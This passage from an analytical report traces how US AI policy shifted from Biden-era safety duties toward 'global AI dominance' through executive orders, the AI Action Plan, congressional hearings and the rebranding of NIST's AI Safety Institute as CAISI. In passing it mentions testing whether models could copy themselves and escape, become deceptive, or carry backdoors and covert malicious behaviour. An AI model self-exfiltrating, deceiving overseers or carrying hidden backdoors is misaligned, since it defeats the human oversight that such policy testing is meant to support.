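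Trump gave the fuller justification three days later in order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The problem was now "barriers to American AI innovation" and AI systems with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", rather than what AI might do. The order made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

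He then told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any action that was, or "may be", inconsistent with the dominance policy or an obstacle to it. Agencies would suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

An action came under review if it might be an obstacle. Reviewers did not have to estimate how much it slowed companies down, and they had no instructions to ask what harm it prevented. In the decision rule from the previous section, they looked for Δq, the added chance of losing the lead, and could leave out Δp, the reduction in the chance of an accident. Defenders of a safety measure now had to show that it was not an obstacle.

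The revocation ended the instructions for Commerce to collect reports on large models and for the standards agency NIST to write red-team guidelines. Guidance that agencies had already issued went into the review rather than lapsing automatically, and agencies had to decide what to do with it.

A week later Trump signed Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", which the administration later cited as a basis for removing AI rules. Some of the deregulation that officials justified by the AI race would probably have happened anyway.

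### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). That phrase is hard to answer on the merits because it describes the mood of the people who object but not what they object to.

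Vance gave reasons elsewhere in the speech. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and said that small firms in Europe faced endless compliance costs under the EU's privacy law and that some had blocked European users. He also suspected the motives behind some safety rules, and said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent (Kowatek, *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*).

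*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) traces that suspicion to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the firms it regulates, because they have more at stake in a rule than any single consumer does. Anyone proposing an AI safety rule ought to answer this argument. It fits Biden's reporting duty rather badly, though, because the computing threshold put the work on the largest developers and spared the small ones. It would fit better if computing became cheap enough for small firms to cross the threshold too.

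Vance left some room for safety objections, even in a speech about opportunity. He said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters", as quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025). He also distinguished between stopping a predator from reaching a child online, which he supported, and stopping an adult from reading something the government considers misinformation. He promised that the administration's coming action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

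### The AI Action Plan

When the White House requested comments on the plan in early 2025, it asked which policies would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. It received more than 10,000 comments, according to *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, an approving analysis from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anyone could submit a safety objection, but the question was about the burdens of regulation, so commenters worried about the technology had to start by raising a subject the White House hadn't asked about.

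The administration released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative in an epigraph quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025). The introduction says the country is in a race that it must win "just like we won the space race". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in a statement reproduced by the law firm Katten. Taken literally, "non-negotiable" would rule out weighing the race against anything else.

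In the text that CNAS annotated, the introduction also credits Trump with rescinding "the Biden Administration's dangerous actions on day one". Those actions were a set of safety rules. A reader who accepts that they were dangerous will expect whoever writes a rule to show that it is harmless, whereas Biden had expected developers to show what their models could do.

Under the plan, the administration would invite businesses and the public to name federal regulations that hinder AI, and the White House budget office would work with agencies to repeal those that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". Officials would also review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The words "unnecessarily" and "unduly" matter because they let an agency argue that a rule is worth the burden it imposes, an argument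 that reviewers under order 14179 did not have to consider.

State rules get similar treatment. According to the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents, the federal government should not send AI-related money to states with "burdensome AI regulations" or interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The passage defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent", so the officials who award the money would decide what they mean. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS expected the deterrent to depend on how broadly officials interpreted "AI-related", and to grow as more federal programmes adopted AI. The funding threat came soon after Congress dropped a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

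Axios (2025) summed up the plan as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wanted "in the name of global competition". That is roughly accurate about developers' legal duties, but it leaves out a substantial amount of safety work in the plan, some of which a critic of the race could have proposed.

In the passage on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, the administration conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Since developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, they can't reliably predict what it will do where lives are at stake. The administration proposed a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and an event where academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses. It justified these proposals on military grounds,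 arguing that with better understanding the country could use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". The research can serve both people who fear loss of control and generals who have to rely on the systems, because unpredictable behaviour worries both.

The administration gave a similar rationale for evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, would test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The administration described American models as a "preview" of what adversaries would soon have. But CAISI would test models "in partnership with" developers, and the plan does not require developers to submit a model or to withhold one that does badly. Over time, regulators "should explore" using evaluations when they apply existing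 law. Agencies would also get guidelines for testing their own systems and would meet at least twice a year to share what they had learned.

The administration went furthest on biosecurity. It wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with "enforcement mechanisms" for this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". However, the duty falls on laboratories and suppliers, not on the companies whose models might help someone design a pathogen.

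Under another section, on preparing for accidents, agencies would add AI failures to their plans for responding to cyber incidents. Egan welcomed this and compared AI with nuclear energy, where a few major accidents undid decades of progress. Someone committed to winning the AI race can fully accept her argument.

### Neutral models and a new Manhattan Project

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out. One would speed up permits for data centres. Another promoted exports of American AI. Its purpose clause, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), calls for the worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models" to secure "continued technological dominance". Biden had also wanted to spread American rules abroad, but Trump's plan criticised international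 bodies for favouring "burdensome regulations", so the rules he promoted abroad would presumably be light.

The other order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerned political bias in language models. The Action Plan had recommended that the government buy only from developers who ensure that their models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and CSET expected the order to work through procurement in the same way. This put a substantial burden of proof on developers. Caleb Withers of CNAS observed that bias "can be in the eye of the beholder" and that models often pick up political leanings from their training data unintentionally. So the administration was willing to make companies demonstrate something about their models before a sale. But it asked for neutrality, and only from companies that wanted federal contracts, whereas Biden had asked for safety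 results from every developer above the threshold.

On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which he credited with helping to win the Second World War. The department would combine federal data and supercomputers in one platform and build AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. It had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields including biotechnology and nuclear energy, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. It would also look for robotic laboratories where AI could direct experiments.

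The order, in the text that Ballotpedia reproduces, requires classification rules, secure supply chains and "the highest standards of vetting" for users. These measures protect the platform from spies and thieves. The order sets no requirements for the AI's behaviour, so it doesn't address whether an AI agent running an experiment might do something its operators did not intend. The annual report to the president must cover research results, partnerships and training, but not accidents. Other laws on laboratory safety still apply.

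### The order against state laws

States had become the main source of new AI obligations because Biden's reporting duty was gone and Congress had passed no general AI law. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), to stop the state obligations he considered excessive. In it he accused Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy".

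Trump made three further objections to state AI laws. He said they create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is hardest on start-ups. He also said some of them force ideology into models, citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that might make a model "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. His third objection was that some states regulate business beyond their borders.

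The patchwork of state laws does burden small companies. One that sells hiring software nationwide has to find out which states require notices, appeals or checks for bias, and it may have no lawyer on staff. That is a reason to have a single rule, but the rule could be strict. To justify the order's "minimally burdensome" standard, and not just "one standard", Trump had to claim that American companies can win only if they are free of "cumbersome regulation". The argument about small companies is also much weaker against laws such as California's on frontier models, which applies to the largest developers.

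Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, though the order doesn't define "onerous". States with laws on the list could lose certain federal broadband money. Agencies would consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

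Commerce's list also had to include state laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. Federal officials were now looking for disclosure rules to challenge, two years after President Biden had ordered developers to disclose their test results. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones, so he did not reject disclosure altogether.

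Under the order, White House advisers would also draft a law to preempt state rules. The draft could not override state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state's own use of AI. The list of exemptions does not include preventing a catastrophe, though officials could add other topics later. The exemptions apply only to the proposed law and don't restrain the task force or the conditions on funding, although the White House said separately that it would leave alone state laws to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud.

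### Comparing the texts

The table compares the main documents up to December 2025. Trump's orders of June and September 2026 came later.

| Document | Stated national goal | What counts as a barrier | Safety duties kept or created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (October 2023) | To lead in AI and in safeguards | Dominant firms that shut out rivals; bureaucracy that slows the government's own use of AI | Reports on large models, tests and computing clusters |
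| Order 14179 (January 2025) | "Global AI dominance" | Any action under order 14110 that may be an obstacle | None named |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | To win a race for global dominance | "Red tape" and burdensome state rules | Security tests with willing developers; research on control; enforced DNA screening |
| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | To win a race for "global technology dominance" | None named | Cybersecurity and vetting of users |
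| Order 14365 (December 2025) | "Global AI dominance" through a light national framework | "Onerous" or conflicting state laws | Child-safety laws exempt from the proposed preemption |

Word counts show how the emphasis changed. The purpose clause of order 14110 contains "risks" twice and "lead" once. The purpose clause of order 14179 refers to leading or leadership three times and never to risk. The December order uses "safety" once, in the exemption for child protection, and "onerous" three times.

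It is easy to read too much into these counts. Order 14110 fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and order 14179 fills two, so comparing their purpose clauses is fairer than comparing the whole texts. The counts also don't measure what a document requires. The Action Plan resembles order 14179 in its use of "dominance" and "race" but contains far more safety work.

Carvão and colleagues developed a more systematic method. They scored AI policy texts on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. For each goal they wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, with the help of subject experts, and checked it against sets of between 10 and 28 policy documents. One of their measures gives extra weight to words that are common in one document and rare in the others. Another, cosine similarity, treats two texts as lists of word weights,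 a and b, and computes

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

When no weight is negative, the result runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

The scores measure what a policy emphasises and are not meant to measure whether it works or is a good idea. They would also be a poor guide to the burden of proof. Biden's order and the Action Plan both discuss biological weapons and cyberattacks at length, so comparing their vocabulary could make them look similar, even though only Biden required developers to report anything. Carvão and colleagues write that betting against AI in the United States "can be seen as unpatriotic", which marginalises cautious voices. They take this point from earlier work, and their scoring method does not test it.

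### What happened to the state laws

A president can instruct the attorney general to sue a state, but the state's law stays in force until a court or Congress overrides it. Many news outlets nonetheless reported in December 2025 that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) called this coverage a failure of basic civics.

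Most states were not deterred. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), a June Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Illinois legislators had voted almost unanimously to make developers of the largest models hire independent auditors to check whether the companies followed their own safety policies. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, describing Illinois as "pretty independent." The audit requirement is a heavier burden on developers than Biden's order had imposed.

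The Associated Press saw no indication that the White House had gone to court under the order or withheld any money. But Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 explainer on a little-known website, reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law in April 2026, the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law. The two accounts may be compatible, because xAI had already brought the case. The department argued that preventing unequal outcomes would force companies to take race, sex and religion into account, in breach of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A judge cannot strike down a state law on the ground of global dominance, even if that is national policy.

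Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 with a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system influences a decision about a job, a loan or medical care, and offer human review where that is "commercially reasonable". The new law drops many of the duties that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked. The timing suggests that federal pressure helped, but businesses had criticised the original law since 2024, and the state had already delayed it. Governors in other states had also rejected broad AI bills as too onerous before Trump signed his order, and legislators had responded with more targeted ones.

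The administration also sent Congress a national framework that would preempt many state laws. In June 2026, leading members of both parties harshly criticized a bipartisan draft in the House. By 26 October, Congress had passed no law overriding the states' AI rules.

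## How congressional hearings sort safety objections

Much of Congress's work on AI has been hearings and unfinished bills. A hearing shows which objections legislators will listen to in public and who has to answer them, even though it changes no rules. An objection can be included or excluded at several points.

The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, chooses a hearing's title. On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rules for Artificial Intelligence". On 8 May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held one titled "Winning the AI Race". According to the committee's notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could "secure U.S. dominance". A witness who thinks AI is dangerous is on topic at the first hearing but has to explain at the second what the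 danger has to do with winning.

The chair also invites most of the witnesses, though the minority party can usually invite some. People without an invitation can send a letter, which the committee may print but the witnesses don't have to answer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the transcript of the 2023 hearing, lists letters from the advocacy group Public Knowledge and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, and a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

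In their opening statements, members then tell the witnesses what they are expected to prove. Each senator gets only a few minutes for questioning, which favours yes-or-no questions. Members decide afterwards what to write into a bill, and the bill still has to pass. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, complained in 2025 that seven bills the committee had approved the year before, some of them on AI standards, "got stuck in the lame duck", the last weeks of the old Congress.

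### Leach's study of six hearings

The 2023 hearing was the first of six on AI oversight that the Judiciary subcommittee held before the end of 2024, while Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then read the testimony in short passages, most about three lines long, grouped the passages by theme, and wrote memos on which understandings of AI the speakers shared.

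Three ideas came up repeatedly in the hearings: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American AI companies are promoting the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism" and argues that senators took all three ideas from industry, often dropping the caveats. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified that its systems could not yet help cure cancer or address climate change, but Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

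According to Leach, witnesses and senators used these ideas to cast other approaches to governing AI as "everything from infeasible to anti-American". The clearest case of "infeasible" concerns a pause. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who testified at the second hearing, had signed a 2023 letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. At that hearing, Blumenthal said that some experts wanted a pause but "I don't think it's going to happen", because the industry was in a gold rush. This was a prediction about what companies would do, and it leaves open whether a pause would be wise.

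Leach relies partly on Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, to support the label "anti-American". Gupta contrasted China's state-driven regulation with Europe's rights-driven approach and America's market-driven one, and warned senators against copying Beijing. His comments make some rules sound foreign, but he also said that "something needs to be done".

Other examples fit less well in context. Leach presents Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, as developing the "distinctly American" approach when she asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI. But in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Montgomery says that the European Union's AI Act follows the same idea and that its approach "makes a ton of sense". Leach also quotes Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, who worried that China was building Communist Party values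 into its AI. Leach treats this as support for unfettered development, but Coons had just said that Congress must not regulate AI as late as it had social media, and he then complained that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. He evidently saw no conflict between competing with China and regulating American companies.

Leach's count of witnesses is also unreliable. The paper says that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen, but its appendix lists 21 participants. By the appendix's labels, eight worked only in the technology industry, three combined it with academia or ethics research, and two had left it. The industry's share is therefore between eight and thirteen of 21, and the higher figure includes industry critics such as Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Still, the list notably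 includes nobody from a trade union or a civil-rights organisation.

Leach did the coding alone, so there is no check on whether another reader would have found the same themes. Leach also looked specifically for industry-dominated framings and illustrated them with quotations, without counting how often they occurred. The paper covers only one subcommittee under one party. It is therefore more useful for identifying the arguments senators heard than for measuring how far those arguments prevailed.

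### Altman on licensing, 2023 and 2025

Altman testified at both the 2023 Judiciary hearing and the 2025 Commerce hearing, so his answers allow a direct comparison.

Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a recording in which a software clone of his voice read remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that safeguards "are not in opposition to innovation". Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing the most capable models. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared this to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. He also agreed that a new agency should be able to take a licence away.

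John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for specific reforms. Altman proposed the licensing agency, tests that a model would have to pass before release, and mandatory audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". The law firm Pillsbury named Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, as supporters of a federal AI agency.

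China came up in this hearing too, when Graham told Altman that without doing something about "the China part of it, you'll never quite get this right". Altman took this as a reason to seek controls with global effect, and neither suggested dropping the licence.

Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, used China differently. He said in his opening statement that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and offered a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). He described even government guidance documents as "seemingly something out of Orwell". Later he asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race for AI" if the country created a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

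Cruz assumed in his question that there was a race and that prior approval would be heavy-handed. A witness who still favoured licences would have had to dispute at least one of those assumptions before answering. Cruz also cited California's SB 1047 as an example and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". None of the witnesses pointed out that only the governor's veto had stopped it.

Altman could consistently have supported licences in 2023 and opposed them in 2025 if AGI still looked distant. In 2023 he told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licences were meant for the approach to AGI, which he said might take a long time, and not for the models that existed then. But in his written statement for the 2025 hearing, he said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office", which by his 2023 reasoning meant that licences would soon be needed.

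Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", but that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works. That may be a sincere change of mind. OpenAI also had more to lose by then, with 500 million weekly users and a $500 billion infrastructure project under way, and the new administration had already revoked Biden's reporting rules. The race frame alone can't explain the change, because Altman had also used it in 2023, when he told the Judiciary subcommittee that "U.S. leadership is critical" in the same statement in which he proposed licences.

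Both Altman's posture and his audience had changed. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, an introduction to the hearing for Tech Policy Press, called it "a notable shift in posture" for Altman and some other industry leaders. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". Even Schatz, who wanted guardrails, began by saying that nobody "even on this side of the dais" was proposing European-style preapproval. Two years earlier, a Republican had called a licence "the simplest way". Different senators sit on the two committees, so this doesn't show that any one of them changed position, but a Democrat now thought it wise to distance himself from the idea before asking about rules.

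### How witnesses answered safety questions

Blumenthal's first round of questions in 2023 shows how easily one objection can replace another in a hearing. He quoted Altman's description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Then he suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had yet to say what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

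A question about human extinction nearly became one about employment, but Marcus, an independent witness, brought it back. The 2025 panel had no independent witness. Its members were Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company. The first senator to question them, Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he would sleep better about the Terminator and Skynet "knowing that you guys are behind the wheel". He then asked them to say, in five words or less, what they needed from government to win the race.

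Senators raised serious safety questions that day, and the answers depended a good deal on what the senator was asking for. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether independent evaluations, "done voluntarily", could help confirm a company's own tests. Altman readily agreed and said outside testers were already "a critical part of that process". In 2023 he had wanted the law to require such audits. The worry about companies evaluating themselves was still welcome in 2025, but Hickenlooper had raised it without asking for a legal requirement.

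Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Smith and Altman whether algorithms could discriminate, and both said they could. Markey then described how biased systems might deny people mortgages and jobs, and promoted his AI Civil Rights Act, which would require companies to find and remove bias before deploying an algorithm. He also criticised Altman for saying that government should respond to privacy problems as they emerge. But he used up his time without asking either man about the bill, so neither had to explain any objection to it before Cruz called on the next senator.

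Concerns about children's safety got a warmer response, including from a Republican, Bernie Moreno of Ohio. He asked Altman, a new father, whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. "I would say not particularly," Altman said. He agreed to have his staff work with Moreno's on a framework, and raised his own concern about people who rely on AI for emotional support. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, brought up the Take It Down Act, a bill she had worked on with Cruz against sharing intimate images, including AI fakes. Although Cruz, the chairman, had called guidance documents Orwellian, he had helped this bill pass both chambers, and it was on its way to the president.

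Technical standards were harder to classify. Cantwell asked the witnesses whether NIST, the federal standards agency, needed to set standards for AI. Three said yes, while Altman thought it unnecessary but possibly helpful. Cantwell argued that common standards had helped the internet grow faster and could do the same for AI. Cruz disagreed, telling the panel that "standards is often code word for regulations". Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, then asked Smith whether other countries would write their own standards if the United States did not. Smith said this had already happened with privacy, because the United States never passed a national law and most large American companies now follow European rules at home. Young asked whether anyone had "violent objections" to Smith's position and heard none. Young had presented standards as a way to influence other countries, which made them easier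 to support at a hearing about winning the AI race.

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, recalled Altman telling him that AI could eliminate 70 percent of jobs or more. Altman said nobody knew how fast the change would come, and that one of the most important things companies could do was to put AI tools in people's hands early. OpenAI was already doing this, which it calls "iterative deployment". Altman had defended the practice in 2023 as a safety measure, arguing that society needs time to get used to AI while the systems are still weak. The argument has some force, since a sudden release would leave less time to adapt, but it doesn't address what happens to workers whose jobs disappear anyway.

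### The case for light rules

Some witnesses opposed stricter rules for reasons unrelated to China. Montgomery made the most careful case in 2023. She wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses of AI, such as those that affect elections, and she wanted companies to assess those systems for bias and disclose what data they had used. But she doubted that the country needed a new agency, because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and creating another might delay action on present harms. As the witness who wanted less regulation, she was the one who had to justify her position at that hearing. Graham said he couldn't understand how anyone could oppose an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever".

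Hirono had a better reply to Montgomery. She said the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at the intended use will have trouble telling the two apart. A rule for the model itself would avoid that problem but also burden people who use it only for harmless tasks.

The executives in 2025 also described practical costs of regulation. Altman said OpenAI often had to launch new features later in the EU because of the long approval process there, even when he considered them safe. He also argued that a standard set too early can lock in a mistake. Intrator worried about building an expensive data centre in a state that later restricted its use. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked what a patchwork of state rules would do to American competitiveness, and Altman said it would be "quite bad". Nobody spoke when she asked whether anyone disagreed,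 but no state official was there to defend a state law. These costs could exist without a foreign rival, and Congress could weigh them against the harm a rule prevents.

Cruz argued that Congress chose a light touch for the internet in the 1990s, and that American technology boomed while Europe regulated and fell behind. His example was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which included Section 230, the provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. At the 2023 hearing, Durbin had called Section 230 the mistake he didn't want to repeat, and blamed the hands-off approach for child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Both senators may be right about the law's effects, since Cruz was talking about investment and productivity and Durbin about injuries, but neither offered a way to compare them. Cruz also credited shale energy for America's growth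 over Europe, so even by his account light regulation of the internet explains only part of it.

### What members want from the race

Legislators from both parties accept the race frame, but they use it to ask for different things. At the 2025 hearing, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wanted faster permits for energy projects. Smith told him that the federal wetlands permit was the slowest, often taking 18 to 24 months, compared with six to nine for state and local permits. Moreno wanted more natural gas. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, objected to American venture capitalists funding Chinese AI companies. Among the Democrats, Tammy Duckworth of Illinois called the administration's planned cuts to national laboratories a "self-sabotaging attack", and Cantwell complained that its tariffs were making enemies of countries that should be buying American technology.

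Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked what the race was. Smith had defined it as a contest over whose technology the rest of the world adopts, since 78 percent of people live outside China and the United States. Altman broadly agreed and said he wanted the whole world using American chips and services like ChatGPT. A race for adoption gives companies a reason to take safety seriously. In his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Smith said that other countries "will use American AI only if they can trust it". If so, a testing rule that made American products more trustworthy could help the United States win, though none of the senators who wanted rules made that argument to Cruz.

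By early 2026, House members were similarly using the AI race to argue for different policies, according to Roll Call. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a January hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". Andy Barr, the Kentucky Republican who wanted more coal, warned at the hearing that the country was "on the precipice of losing" because China was building new coal-fired power plants. That month, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations" and promoted his own bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, later said that another bill, which would require certain chips to be able to verify their location, was also about "winning the AI arms race".

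That last bill puts a new requirement on an American industry, justified by competition with China. Members seem more willing to burden companies to keep technology from China than to protect people from the technology.

A few members have noticed that invoking the AI race settles little about policy. Brett Guthrie, who often invokes it, compared the pace of Chinese and American rail-building at a September 2025 hearing on broadband permits, but added, "We don't want to just do what China does." Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, went further at a Ways and Means subcommittee hearing in January 2026, saying that talk of winning the AI race with China had become "commonplace". He worried that members kept repeating it without saying "what strategies do we have".

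## How agency guidance redefined safety work

Federal scientists learn which tests to run from memos, research agreements and contract terms written by lower-level officials, rather than from a president's order or a senator's question. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) uses the term "intermediate instruments" for documents that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures. In 2025 and early 2026, officials rewrote several of these to fit the policy of "global AI dominance" that Trump had set in Executive Order 14179, dropping some kinds of safety work and renaming others.

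### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Its staff were to find out whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and whether they might become deceptive as they advanced. Trump revoked the order behind the institute but kept the institute. When NIST staff feared mass layoffs in February 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that gutting the institute would seem inconsistent with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing.

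Lutnick kept the office but announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reason, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example, and the complaint fits the institute poorly, since it tested models under voluntary agreements and had no power to regulate. Lutnick also promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" and that their systems would stay "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this "somewhat contradictory language" in an opinion piece the next day. Lutnick may have meant to keep standards that guard against weapons and drop the rest, which would reconcile the two promises.

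The list of tasks supports that reading. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, and help the United States dominate international standards. So the office that looks for dangers in American models must also argue abroad that they need little regulation.

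CAISI would still test for the misuse risks that critics had raised, such as cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Deceptive models were no longer on the list of risks, though CAISI would look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Lutnick's statement does mention threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", and the words "such as" leave the list open. But the word "demonstrable" puts the burden of proof on whoever raises a new risk, so someone who fears loss of control would have to show the danger before the office would look for it.

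Safety advocates mostly thought the institute's work would continue after it was renamed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise reported that the staff would pay more attention to commercial potential but keep evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

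American talk of dominance probably does not explain the whole change. Fortune noted that Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that the institute would stop working on bias and disinformation. The British government was not trying to dominate the world in AI. It may have been following Washington, since the renaming came days after Vance's speech in Paris, but it may also have decided independently that security was the part of AI safety worth funding.

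### What NIST told its research partners

Much of the institute's research depended on a consortium of more than 280 outside organisations. NIST's original call for members had invited "all organizations interested in AI safety". In March 2025 WIRED reported, in an article that EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, that a new agreement for these partners no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. NIST had also removed work on tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. One working group would now build testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

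The new agreement asked researchers to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Trump had used almost the same words to state the purpose of order 14179 less than two months earlier. One researcher who had worked with the institute asked, "What does it even mean for humans to flourish?" The question is reasonable, since researchers have to design experiments around the phrase.

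Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, said the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House" and that rewriting the plan was probably necessary for the institute "to continue to exist". WIRED could not establish whether anyone at the White House had taken part, or whether the wording would change much of the research. NIST had just lost dozens of employees to the government's cost-cutting campaign, so its managers had good reason to adopt the president's vocabulary without being told to. Another researcher, who thought the changes would leave discriminatory algorithms unchecked, asked WIRED for anonymity for fear of reprisal.

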